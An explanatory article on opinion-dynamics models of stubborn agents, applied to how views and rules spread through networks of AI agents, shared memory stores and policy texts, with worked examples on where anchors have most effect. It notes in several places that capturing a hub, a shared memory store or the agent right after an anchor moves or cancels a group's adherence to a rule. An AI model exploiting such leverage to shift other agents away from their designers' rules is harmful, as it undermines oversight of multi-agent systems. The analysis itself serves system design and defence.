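# Where stubborn agents sit in a network, and why hubs are the places to capture

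## Drawing the network of who reads whom

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how members of a group change their views when they learn the views of others. A stubborn agent is a member that influences others and never revises its own view. The models were first applied to people, and *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) traces them from Asch's study of group pressure in 1951, through French's theory of social power in 1956, to the averaging rule that DeGroot published in 1974. Researchers now apply the same models to groups of AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, reading and writing messages, files and records.

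Such a group can drift away from the values its designers intended. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss a topic for 80 rounds. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while on veganism the groups leaned the other way. A designer who wants to prevent such drift can add an anchor, a stubborn agent or source placed deliberately to hold the group to a view.

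An anchor can hold a group to a bad view just as well as to a good one. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) gave a value-laden instruction to only the first agent in a writing pipeline of planner, drafter and reviser, and the resulting shift reached the end of the chain almost undiminished. An anchor is captured when an attack or a fault makes it hold and spread the wrong view. The designer therefore has to hold the group steady without misleading it, and both depend on who reads whom. The influence network maps this as a graph whose arrows run from each source to the agents that read it. The weight on each arrow measures how much the source moves the reader.

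### Views as numbers

In these models a view is a number from 0 to 1. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, give the example of people's opinion of the economy, with 1 for perfect satisfaction and 0 for an extremely negative view. For a group of AI agents, the number might be support for a rule such as "ask a person before deleting customer data", with 1 for backing the rule fully and 0 for disregarding it. Each number covers one question, so a designer who cares about five rules has to track five sets of views, and possibly five sets of weights.

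Studies have extracted the number from language models in three ways. Yazici and colleagues had a second model score each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), then rescaled the result. The *ValueFlow* team asked each agent ten yes–no questions about each value, and a judging model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, used no judge and computed the model's stated confidence in a claim from the probabilities it gave to each digit of its answer. All three methods measure what an agent expresses, so for a rule about deletion it would probably be better to count how often the agent actually asks in test cases.

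### Two rules for revising a view

Under the DeGroot rule, each agent replaces its view with a weighted average of the views it reads:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the view of agent i after round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to source j. Each agent's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Suppose agent A starts with a view of 0.4 and reads two sources. It gives weight 0.6 to B, whose view is 0.9, and weight 0.4 to C, whose view is 0.2. After one round A's view is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A's starting view has no effect on this result because A gives itself no weight.

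An agent can keep some of its last view by counting itself among its sources. This matters in a star, where a central agent reads the outer agents and they read only the centre. If the centre starts at 1, the outer agents start at 0, and no agent gives weight to its own last view, the centre and the outer agents swap views every round forever. Ghaderi and Srikant show that a small self-weight, equal for all agents, stops the swapping, and that the size of this weight does not change the group's final views.

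Friedkin and Johnsen added a permanent pull towards the starting view:

xᵢ(t+1) = ψᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − ψᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The new quantity ψ is the agent's susceptibility, the weight from 0 to 1 that its settled view gives to others rather than to its own starting view. *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey by Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), describes an agent at 1 as fully open to influence and an agent at 0 as never moving. If A has a susceptibility of 0.75, the same round ends with A at 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.565. If B and C keep their views, A stays at 0.565 in every later round, because its starting view enters the sum again each time.

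Susceptibility is easy to confuse with speed. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, who report that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule fits language-model agents closely, split an agent's resistance into two parts: γ, its attachment to its starting view, and α, the weight it keeps on its view from the round before. Solving for the settled view gives

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

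With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, ψ is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. With γ = 0, ψ equals 1 for every α below 1, so an agent with no attachment to its start will eventually move all the way to where its sources lead it, even if it revises slowly. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an agent is stubborn just because it barely moves in one round.

In Ghaderi and Srikant's version, an agent's starting view counts as K additional neighbours, so an agent that reads d sources has a susceptibility of d / (d + K). With K = 1, that is 0.5 for an agent with one source and 0.8 for the same agent with four. If AI agents behave anything like this, each new feed weakens the influence of the starting view.

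In this notation a stubborn agent is one with ψ = 0. Noorazar calls it "fully stubborn" and notes that other papers call it a leader, a media source or an inflexible agent. Any agent that revises its view even slightly after reading others is an ordinary agent.

### Arrows follow reading

Under the test in *ValueFlow*, an arrow runs from agent j to agent i when text that j produced appears in i's input. An organisation chart is a poor guide to these arrows because it can show different networks as the same lead with helpers underneath. In the coding tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a subagent returns its result to the agent that called it, so the network is a star. Members of an agent team message each other directly and share a task list, so their network also has arrows between the helpers. Agents can also read each other's text without exchanging messages.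 On Anthropic's hosted platform, agents with separate conversation histories share one filesystem, so one agent can pick up a file that another left.

A hub is a node with far more readers than most, and a leaf is a node with one connection. In a star, the centre is the hub and the outer agents are leaves.

Some nodes are texts that agents read, such as a policy document, a memory store or a standing instruction. These texts influence the agents but don't change in response to what the agents write to each other, so each has a susceptibility of 0 and is mathematically a stubborn agent. A text's view is the score it would get on the scale used for the agents' answers. A text that twenty agents read should be one node with twenty arrows, because one edit to it changes what all twenty read.

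Abedini and colleagues treat an agent's system prompt (the instructions it receives before any task) as part of its starting view. This is reasonable when the instructions are private to one agent. When several agents share them, it is more useful to draw the instructions as a separate node, because the designer will want to know what happens if that text changes. Doing both would count the same text twice.

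A shared memory store is a record that several agents write to and later retrieve from. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that a developer attaches to many sessions, either as read-only, for standards and conventions, or as writable. A read-only store is stubborn as long as nobody edits it from outside. A writable store can change with each write, so it needs arrows from its writers as well as to its readers, and it can be treated as stubborn only between writes.

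### Where the weights come from

The easiest way to find out who reads whom is from logs. The agent system in *Raven* (2026) records which output each later agent consumed, and *MAP-Graph* (2026) attaches lineage and access data to shared memory. Reads and writes of Anthropic's memory stores appear in the session's event stream, and according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from. These records show which arrows belong in the network. To weight the arrows, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, add up the messages a reader received from each source, discounting older and lower-quality ones, and scale the totals so that each reader's weights sum to 1.

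This measures exposure, which can be far from influence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model with limited attention takes in only part of its input and concentrates on the most prominent sources. They model this by raising each source's score to the power 1/β, where β is the width of attention, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose three sources of equal standing have exposures of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1, their weights equal their exposures. At β = 0.5, the weights become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the third source has almost no weight even though it appears in the log of what the agent received.

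Changing one source and measuring the shift gives better evidence. Dhayalkar does this for pairs of agents, and defines the realized weight as the distance the reader moved divided by the initial distance between the two views. If an agent at 0.35 reads a peer at 0.80 and revises to 0.44, the realized weight is 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.20. Models also change their answers when asked again with no new input, so Dhayalkar ran a control without any peer message. If the agent in the example moves to 0.38 in the control, the peer accounts for only 0.06 of the movement, and the weight falls to about 0.13.

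Other tests differ mainly in what they swap:

- *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) repeats the exchange many times and compares how often the reader picks each answer before and after the message. This deals with the randomness of model outputs.
- *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) replaces the peer's message with neutral filler of the same length, so that the mere presence of more text does not pass for persuasion.
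- *ValueFlow* varies the average view of five earlier responses and fits a straight line to the reader's answers. The slope, a one-step cousin of susceptibility, averaged 0.33 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for Gemma3-27B across 56 values.
- *IF-MAP* (2026) changes one agent's prompt, holds everything else fixed and measures the output of the whole system. That captures an agent's total effect through all paths, and so it cannot stand in for the weight of a single arrow.

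The *ValueFlow* slopes differ between values as well as between models. Three values the team picked for comparison had slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, so a weight measured on one question may be badly off for another. Weights also transfer poorly between graphs. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) warns that weights fitted to a group's opinion data mix the agents' own behaviour with the particular graph they sat in, a problem that pairwise tests avoid.

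It is harder to say how far the averaging rules can be trusted at all. Dhayalkar measured eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that, when the two views were at least 0.30 apart, between 5% and 24% of updates moved away from the peer, which no set of non-negative weights can reproduce. The weights also changed with the wording of the message. Yazici and colleagues found that their agents converged at about the speed the DeGroot rule implies, but the rule's forecasts of whether final views would be for, neutral or against were no better than guessing.

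These results count more against the plain DeGroot rule than against the version with a starting pull, where a model's built-in lean can be included as its starting view. This requires measuring the starting view by questioning the agent alone. The stance assigned in its prompt is not a safe substitute, given how little assigned stances mattered in the bitcoin and veganism runs. Neither rule accounts for an agent moving away from a peer's view. A drawn network is therefore a first estimate, to be checked against the running group.

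### A system with seven nodes

In a small support team of AI agents, an orchestrator directs four workers. It divides each task among them and combines their answers. Only the orchestrator reads the company handbook. The workers look up earlier cases in a memory store that can't be changed during the session. The rule is again "ask a person before deleting customer data". The handbook requires this, so its view is 1. The stored cases come from a period when agents deleted first and asked afterwards, so the store's view is 0. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

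```
HANDBOOK ──0.40──► ORCHESTRATOR ──0.60──► each of WORKERS 1–4 ◄──0.40── MEMORY STORE
                        ▲                           │
                        └──────── 0.15 each ────────┘
```

| Node | Reads (weight) | Readers | Starting view | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory store | nothing during the session | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Orchestrator | handbook (0.40), each worker (0.15) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
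| Each worker | orchestrator (0.60), memory store (0.40) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the influence network, the handbook is a leaf and the store is a hub with as many readers as the orchestrator, even though an organisation chart would have the handbook at the top and probably omit the store. The store is also a rival anchor, a stubborn agent that holds the opposing view, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

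One round of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule takes the orchestrator to 0.8 × (0.40 × 1 + 4 × 0.15 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each worker goes to 0.8 × (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.484. Further rounds bring the orchestrator down to about 0.69 and the workers to about 0.43, so the four workers, which handle the data, end up slightly against a rule the handbook requires.

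## Computing how far one position moves the group

In the support team, the orchestrator settles at about 0.69 and the workers at about 0.43. Both figures combine the influence of the handbook, the memory store and five starting views, and running more rounds does not separate these influences. To separate them, a designer needs each node's influence share, the fraction of the group's final average view that comes from that node's view. The calculation depends on which views never move, so it is easiest to begin with a group where every view moves.

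### Nobody is stubborn

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies people who revise their views by the DeGroot rule. If a chain of reading connects every member to every other, and the views don't swap back and forth forever, everyone ends at the same view, which is the average of the starting views weighted by the influence shares.

To find the shares, Golub and Jackson use the fact that one extra round of averaging at the start cannot change where the group ends. If v is the list of shares and wᵢⱼ is again the weight that agent i gives to source j, this requires

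vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢⱼ

An agent's share is therefore the sum of its readers' shares, each multiplied by the weight that reader gives the agent. An agent with one influential reader can have a larger share than an agent with several readers whom nobody else reads. The vector of shares, v, is called the stationary vector of the weight matrix.

When all links run both ways and each agent weights its neighbours equally, a node's share of influence is its number of links divided by the total for all nodes. In a star with a hub and five leaves, the hub has five links and each leaf has one, for a total of ten, so the hub's share is 0.5 and each leaf's is 0.1. If the hub starts at 1 and the leaves at 0, all six agents settle at 0.5, provided each gives its own opinion the same small weight, which a star needs in order to converge.

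Counting links doesn't give an agent's share of influence when the weights are unequal. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, a star network, each outer agent gives the centre a weight a, the centre gives the outer agents a total weight b, and everyone puts their remaining weight on their own previous view. The centre's share is a / (a + b), however many outer agents there are. When a and b are both 0.1, the share is 0.5. Lowering b to 0.01 raises the share to 0.91, while lowering a to 0.01 instead reduces it to 0.09, even though the links are the same in all three cases.

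Another of their examples is a line of agents. Each gives 0.9 of its weight to the agent before it and 0.1 to the agent after it, except that the first agent gives the 0.9 to itself. In a long line, the first agent's share is about 0.89, even though only one other agent gives it any weight.

Golub and Jackson mainly ask whether a large group can find the truth when each member starts with the truth plus an independent error. They prove that the final view approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence share shrinks to zero. A star with equal weights fails this condition. Its hub has half of all the link ends however many leaves there are, so the final view always includes half of the hub's error.

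More generally, some node keeps a lasting share whenever a small, fixed number of agents gets a steady amount of attention, direct or indirect, from everyone else. Two conditions together rule out lasting shares, though neither is enough alone. Small sets of agents must not receive vastly more weight than they give out, and they must give at least some minimum weight to the bulk of the population.

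Fast agreement is no evidence that a group meets these conditions. If everyone reads a single agent, the group agrees after one round and repeats any error that agent made.

### One stubborn agent and no rival

If one member of the group is stubborn and everyone else is fully open to influence, the stubborn agent's share becomes 1, wherever it sits. Ghaderi and Srikant prove this for any connected network.

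Once the views have settled, every ordinary agent must hold the same view as the stubborn agent. If the lowest view among the ordinary agents were below the stubborn agent's, the agent holding it would be averaging sources whose views were no lower, so all its sources would have to hold exactly the same view. The same would be true of their sources, and so on along the chain to the stubborn agent, whose view was assumed to be higher. This contradiction shows that no ordinary agent can end below the stubborn agent, and the same argument shows that none can end above it. The argument requires a chain of reading from every ordinary agent back to the stubborn one. A network of one-way arrows may lack such chains, and a stubborn agent that nobody reads has no influence.

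The anchor's position affects how long the other agents take to reach its value. In the five-leaf star, let the anchor hold 1 and everyone else start at 0. An anchor at the hub brings all five leaves to 1 in a single round. An anchor at a leaf supplies only a fifth of the hub's input, so the other agents reach only 0.67 after 10 rounds and need 42 to come within 0.01 of the anchor. A team of AI agents that stops after a few exchanges might never get close to the state the theorem describes.

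A larger group also takes longer to settle. If 101 agents all read each other equally and one is stubborn, that agent supplies 1% of what each of the others reads. The gap between the group and the stubborn agent then shrinks by 1% a round and takes about 69 rounds to halve. Without the stubborn agent, the same group would agree almost at once. For fully stubborn agents, Ghaderi and Srikant's bounds imply that the settling time in such a group is proportional to its size. For a ring, where each agent reads two neighbours, their upper bound grows with the square of the size.

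Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019), in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation*, measured how closely a group follows a lone stubborn agent as it moves toward that agent's view. They added up, over time, the gaps between that agent's view and everyone else's. In simulated networks of 50 agents and 200 links, the group generally followed agents with more links more closely, though it followed some agents more closely than others that had more links. The gaps were much larger when the network consisted of two communities with very few links between them.

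### Rival anchors

With a second stubborn agent at the opposing view, position affects the final result and not only the speed. Let x be the list of the ordinary agents' views and s the list of the stubborn agents' views. Split the table of weights into two parts: Q₁₁ for the weights that ordinary agents give each other, and Q₁₂ for the weights that they give to stubborn agents. One round of averaging is then

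x(t+1) = Q₁₁ x(t) + Q₁₂ s

When the views have settled, another round leaves x as it is, so x = Q₁₁ x + Q₁₂ s. Moving the first term to the left and solving for x gives

x = (I − Q₁₁)⁻¹ Q₁₂ s

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse exists as long as every ordinary agent has a chain of sources leading back to some stubborn agent. Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013), in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality*, note that it can also be written as the sum I + Q₁₁ + Q₁₁² + …, which helps in interpreting it. The first term covers what agents read directly from the anchors, the second covers what reaches them through one ordinary agent, the third through two, and so on.

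The ordinary agents' starting views do not appear in the formula. Each ordinary agent settles at a weighted average of the anchors' views, and an anchor's influence share is its average weight across the ordinary agents.

Take the five-leaf star again and let one leaf be a rival anchor that holds 0. If the designer puts an anchor at the hub, the other four leaves read nothing else and settle at 1, for a sum of 4. If the designer puts the anchor at another leaf instead, the four ordinary agents are the hub and the three remaining leaves. Those three leaves copy the hub, so the hub's settled view h satisfies

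h = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × h

This gives h = 0.5. All four ordinary agents settle at 0.5, for a sum of 2, so capturing the hub moves the group twice as far as capturing the leaf.

The weights in the formula are also probabilities. Suppose a random walk starts at an ordinary agent, steps to one of its sources with probability equal to that source's weight, and repeats until it reaches a stubborn agent. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) proves that the chance of ending at a given anchor equals the weight of that anchor's view in the starting agent's expected view. The walk runs from reader to source, against the arrows. If agents copied one source at each update, the walk would retrace where an agent's current view came from. In the star with anchors on two leaves, a walk from the hub goes to either anchor with probability 0.2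 and otherwise visits an ordinary leaf and returns to the hub. It is equally likely to end at either anchor.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, agents meet one source at a time. The weight of an arrow is how often the reader meets the source multiplied by how far the reader moves at each meeting. With rival anchors, the agents' views never settle, and the formula gives only their long-run averages. For example, an ordinary agent might meet a source at 0 and a source at 1 equally often. If it moves halfway towards the source each time, its view varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If it moves all the way, its view is always 0 or 1. An auditor who tests such an agent once could find full support for a rule or none, so the test has to run over many rounds.

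An electrical circuit gives the same answers. If each link is a resistor, with the anchor held at 1 volt and the rivals at 0, the voltage at every other node equals its settled view. This works because the currents at an ordinary node must cancel, which makes its voltage an average of its neighbours' voltages. In the star, the hub lies between two equal resistors, so its voltage is 0.5. No current flows to the other leaves, so they have the same voltage as the hub.

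Some results that are tedious to get from the matrix are obvious in the circuit:

- A dead-end branch with no anchor in it takes the view of the node where it joins the rest.
- On a chain of five nodes with anchors at 0 and 1 on its ends, the three nodes between them settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
- Extra routes to an anchor strengthen its pull even when they are no shorter than the existing one.

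Baumann and colleagues use this last point to predict which of two opposed agents a member will side with. They compare the member's resistance distance to each agent, which takes into account all routes, not just the shortest.

A resistor conducts equally well in both directions, so the circuit works only if each link has a single strength that sets the weights at both ends. The circuit fails if one ordinary agent reads another that never reads the first, which is common among AI agents. The matrix and the random walk still work in that case.

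### Harmonic influence centrality

Vassio and colleagues use the formula to score each node. A node's score, called its harmonic influence centrality, is the sum of the ordinary agents' final views when that node is fixed at 1 and the rival anchors are fixed at 0. In the star with one rival leaf, the hub scores 4 and each other leaf scores 2. The node with the highest score is the best place for a single additional anchor. Choosing several places at once is harder because the anchors' effects overlap.

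The direct way to get the scores is to solve the equations again for each candidate, since fixing a new node changes both Q₁₁ and Q₁₂. Vassio and colleagues instead let the nodes compute all the scores together by passing numbers to their neighbours. Their method is designed for a tree, a network without loops, where cutting any link leaves two separate parts. Each node i sends each neighbour j two numbers about the part on i's side of the link:

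- f(i→j) is the view at which i would settle if j were fixed at 1.
- g(i→j) is the sum of the views in that part, including i's own, if i were fixed at 1.

When all links have equal strength, the numbers follow from those that i has received from its other neighbours k:

f(i→j) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ (1 − f(k→i)))

g(i→j) = 1 + Σₖ f(k→i) g(k→i)

The products in the second line are valid because the rivals all hold the view 0. If k settles at 0.5 instead of 1, every view in the part of the network behind k also halves.

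The leaves begin. A rival leaf sends 0 and 0. An ordinary leaf sends 1 and 1, because nothing behind it pulls the other way. Once a node has heard from all its neighbours, its score is the sum of f × g over them. (Vassio and colleagues add 1 for the chosen node itself, so in their version the star's scores are 5 and 3.)

In the star, the hub receives f = 1 and g = 1 from each of the four ordinary leaves, and f = 0 and g = 0 from the rival, so its score is 4. The hub sends each ordinary leaf f = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and g = 1 + 3 = 4. The value of f is 0.5 because one of the hub's other neighbours is the rival. The leaf's score is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2, which matches the earlier calculation.

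On a tree, the method gives exact results in at most as many steps as there are links between the two nodes furthest apart. In a network with loops, messages can circle back to where they started, so the method counts some influence more than once and tends to overestimate the scores. Vassio and colleagues tested it on random networks with many loops. In one with 15 nodes, it found the three highest-scoring nodes. In two with 500 nodes, it found the highest-scoring node and ranked nodes, on average, fewer than three places from their correct positions. The errors in the scores first shrank and then grew as the messages continued, which is a reason to stop early.

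The approximation has no general guarantee for networks with loops, and the tests did not cover one-way links. For a few hundred AI agents, solving the exact equations for every candidate takes little compute, so the approximation is probably worth using only for much larger populations or when nobody knows the full network.

### The same average can hide a split

The sum of the agents' views does not show which agents a stubborn agent has moved. Acemoglu and colleagues work through a network of two groups joined by a single link. Each group contains one stubborn agent, and everyone in a group is linked to everyone else in it. Suppose each group has six agents, and the stubborn agent is at 1 in the first group and at 0 in the second. In the first group, the ordinary agents settle at 0.9, except for the one on the connecting link, which settles at 0.8. In the second group, the values are 0.1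 and 0.2. The overall average is 0.5, although every ordinary agent is at least 0.3 away from it. As the groups grow, the ordinary agents in each approach the view of their own stubborn agent.

The opposite happens in networks that Acemoglu and colleagues call highly fluid. In these networks, a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point long before the walk meets a stubborn agent. Nearly every agent therefore has about the same chance of ending at each stubborn agent, and nearly the same expected view. Roughly, this requires a short mixing time (the number of steps the walk takes to become nearly independent of its start) and only a small fraction of all links leading to stubborn agents. Acemoglu and colleagues combine these quantities into a fluidity F. They prove that, when the stubborn agents' views run from 0 to 1, the fraction of agents whose expected view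 is more than ε away from a common value is at most 1 / (εF). With F = 200, at most a tenth of the agents are more than 0.05 away.

Large random networks can be highly fluid, and so can small-world networks (mostly local links with some long-range shortcuts) and networks with a few very large hubs. In a highly fluid network, a designer can shift the common level but can't use an anchor to move only a few chosen agents. A network with an anchor at a dominant hub may no longer be highly fluid, because a large fraction of all links then leads to a stubborn agent.

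Agents can share the same expected view without reaching a consensus. Their views at any given moment can be quite different because each varies independently around the shared average.

### Partly stubborn agents

So far every ordinary agent has been fully open to influence. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, the starting view of an agent with a susceptibility ψ below 1 acts as one more anchor. Ghaderi and Srikant draw it as an extra node, connected only to the agent in question. In the random walk, each visit to the agent ends the walk with probability 1 − ψ, and the walk then counts towards that agent's starting view. The formula becomes

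x = (I − ΨW)⁻¹ (I − Ψ) x(0)

where W is the full table of weights, Ψ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal, and x(0) lists the starting views, including those of the fully stubborn agents.

The result that a lone anchor brings everyone to its view from any position therefore no longer holds. The table gives the sum of the ordinary agents' views in the five-leaf star when they all start at 0 and the anchor stays at 1.

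| Rival | Susceptibility of ordinary agents | Anchor at the hub | Anchor at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| None | 0.8 | 4 | 1.38 |
| One leaf at 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| One leaf at 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.88 |

With a susceptibility of 0.8, a stubborn agent at the hub moves the group nearly three times as far as one at a leaf, even without a rival. Influence loses a fifth of its strength at every agent it passes through, and from a leaf it must pass through more agents to reach the rest of the group. Language-model agents with built-in leanings are probably closer to this case than to full susceptibility, so a designer should not count on a badly placed stubborn agent to eventually bring the whole group to its position.

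Greater stubbornness does not make up for a poor position either. In *Leveraging Network Topology in a Two-way Competition for Influence*, Shrinate, Seshadri and Tripathy (2025) give an example with two partly stubborn agents. The more stubborn agent, with susceptibility 0.2, has an influence share of 1/3, while the other, with susceptibility 0.8, has 2/3. Lowering the first agent's susceptibility to 0.01, which makes it almost immovable, raises its share only to 0.4.

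For the support team, the formula gives each source's weight in the settled views. The last column averages these weights over the orchestrator and the four workers to give the influence shares.

| Source and its view | Weight in the orchestrator's view | Weight in each worker's view | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook (1) | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Memory store (0) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
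| Orchestrator's starting view (0.8) | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Workers' starting views (0.5), all four together | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The memory store moves this team more than the handbook. Every worker reads the store directly, while the handbook reaches them only through the orchestrator. A source's share is also the amount the group's average changes when that source goes from 0 to 1. Replacing the old cases with ones that follow the rule would therefore raise the team's average from 0.48 to 0.85, and the workers would go from 0.43 to 0.85. If an attack or a fault changed the handbook from 1 to 0 instead, the team's average would fall to 0.24.

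## Choosing places for several anchors

The orchestrator and workers in the support team settle at an average of 0.48 on the rule about deleting data, which is low for a rule that the handbook requires. A designer could raise the average by turning an existing node into an anchor, for example by making the orchestrator back the rule whatever the workers report. Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas study this task in *Opinion maximization in social networks*. The designer could also add a new anchor and choose a limited number of agents to read it. Hunter and Zaman work out where such an anchor has the most effect in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018, final version 2022).

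Adding an anchor influences its readers less than converting a node influences that node, because a converted node ignores all its former sources, while a reader of an added anchor keeps its old sources and gives the new one a share of the weight. In the support team, the handbook is already an anchor, so the designer can give it more readers. The table assumes that a worker who starts reading the handbook gives it a weight of 0.25 and reduces the other weights in proportion. The averages include any agents the designer has fixed at 1.

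| Change to the support team | Average view |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| One worker also reads the handbook | 0.51 |
| All four workers also read the handbook | 0.61 |
| One worker becomes an anchor at 1 | 0.64 |
| The orchestrator becomes an anchor at 1 | 0.66 |
| The orchestrator and one worker become anchors at 1 | 0.75 |

Converting the orchestrator alone takes the average to 0.66, and converting one worker alone takes it to 0.64. Converting both takes it to 0.75, less than the 0.82 it would reach if the two gains added up. The two anchors' effects overlap, so a designer can't score each place separately and take the highest scores. Correcting the memory store would do more than any of these changes, taking the average to 0.85.

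### A line with a rival at one end

Suppose a line has a rival anchor at position 0 and ordinary agents at positions 1 to 5. Each agent is fully open to influence and gives its neighbours equal weight. If the designer converts the agent at position k into an anchor with view 1, everyone beyond k settles at 1, and the views between the rival and k rise in even steps from 0 to 1. The views of all five agents, including the converted one, add up to 5.5 − k/2. The best place is therefore right beside the rival, where the new anchor cuts the rival off from everyone else. Positions 1 to 4 all have two links, so ranking them by number of links doesn't separate the best from the worst.

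The answer changes if the designer adds an anchor that only the agent at position k reads, and that agent gives the anchor the same weight as each of its neighbours. The agent then settles at k / (k + 1).

| Position k | Total if the agent becomes an anchor | Share of the agent's gap to 1 that one new source closes | Total if the agent reads an added anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
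| 2 | 4.5 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4/5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5/6 | 2.5 |

The last column is the product of the second and third. The agent at position 1 still reads the rival directly, so a new source brings its value only halfway to 1. This makes positions 2 and 3 the best places.

In the five-leaf star with a rival on one leaf, the hub's lead over an ordinary leaf is also smaller for an added anchor than for conversion. Conversion gives 5 at the hub and 3 at the leaf, while an added anchor gives 2.5 and 2. A designer who can only add anchors should therefore not rely on figures for conversion.

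Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues, in *Targeting Influence in a Harmonic Opinion Model*, compute the best reply to a rival on larger networks, again by conversion. On a square grid of 121 nodes with a rival in the centre, the best place is one of the rival's four neighbours. When they joined two grids by a single link and put a rival in one of them, nodes near the link were competitive with nodes near the rival. In a ring of one-way links, where each agent reads only the one before it, an anchor immediately after the rival wins every agent except the rival. Likewise, a single captured agent immediately after the designer's anchor would cancel it completely.

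### Why each further anchor adds less

Two properties make it possible to choose several places well without trying every combination. The total view is monotone, meaning that adding another anchor at 1 never lowers it. It is also submodular, meaning that a place adds no more to a set of anchors than it adds to any smaller set contained in it. On the line with one rival, converting position 1 adds 5 if there are no other anchors. If position 3 is already an anchor, the total starts at 4 and converting position 1 adds only 1.

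The random walk from reader to source explains both properties. When the designer's anchors are at 1 and the rivals at 0, an agent's settled view is the chance that its walk reaches one of the designer's anchors before it reaches a rival. A new anchor can stop a walk that would have ended at a rival, but it can't send any walk to a rival, so it never lowers any agent's view. It changes the outcome only for walks that reach it before any other anchor and would otherwise have ended at a rival. Boyd and colleagues give a short proof that placing more of the designer's anchors elsewhere can't enlarge that set of walks.

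The proof by Gionis and colleagues also gives the size of the gain from converting node j:

gain = (1 − xⱼ) × Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ

Here xⱼ is the view of j before its conversion, and Pᵢⱼ is the chance that a walk from i reaches j before ending anywhere else, with Pⱼⱼ = 1. The first factor measures how far j still has to move, and the second measures how much of the group follows j. On the line with no other anchor, position 1 has a view of 0 and every walk passes through it, so the gain from converting it is 1 × 5 = 5. With an anchor at position 3, the view at position 1 is 1/3. The walk from position 1 counts for 1, the walk from position 2 reaches position 1 half the time, and the anchor stops all the others, so the gain is 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

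This formula also shows when an anchor would be wasted on a hub. If the hub's view is already 0.95, the first factor is 0.05, so even a hundred followers bring a gain of at most about 5.

The argument works only if the new anchor holds the highest view in the group. An anchor at 0.8 can lower the average if it displaces sources that held agents at 0.9. Hunter and Zaman prove both properties for an added anchor at 1 and any choice of readers, in networks that can have one-way links and unequal weights.

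### Picking one place at a time

The greedy method converts the node that adds most to the total, keeps it, recomputes every remaining candidate's gain, and repeats until all the anchors are placed. The approach goes back to Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, who asked in 2003 which people to recruit first so that a product or an idea spreads as far as possible. In their models a person either adopts or doesn't, and adopters can bring in their neighbours. Researchers later applied the method to models in which people average their views. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for any monotone and submodular total, the greedy method secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best attainable gain.

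To prove the bound for greedy placement, let the shortfall be the best gain attainable with k anchors minus the gain so far. Adding all k of the best places now would close the shortfall. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so one of them must close 1/k or more of the shortfall, and the greedy pick does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall, so after k picks the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best gain. This limit is 25% for two anchors, about 30% for three, and always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

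The greedy method can fall short if the line is changed to have rivals at both ends, at positions 0 and 6. A single anchor anywhere between them gives a total of 3, so the method might start in the middle. The best second place is then position 1 or 5, for a total of 4. Anchors at 1 and 5 together would give 5, because they block both rivals' influence on the positions between them. The greedy method therefore achieves 80% of the best gain, slightly above the 75% that the theorem guarantees for two anchors.

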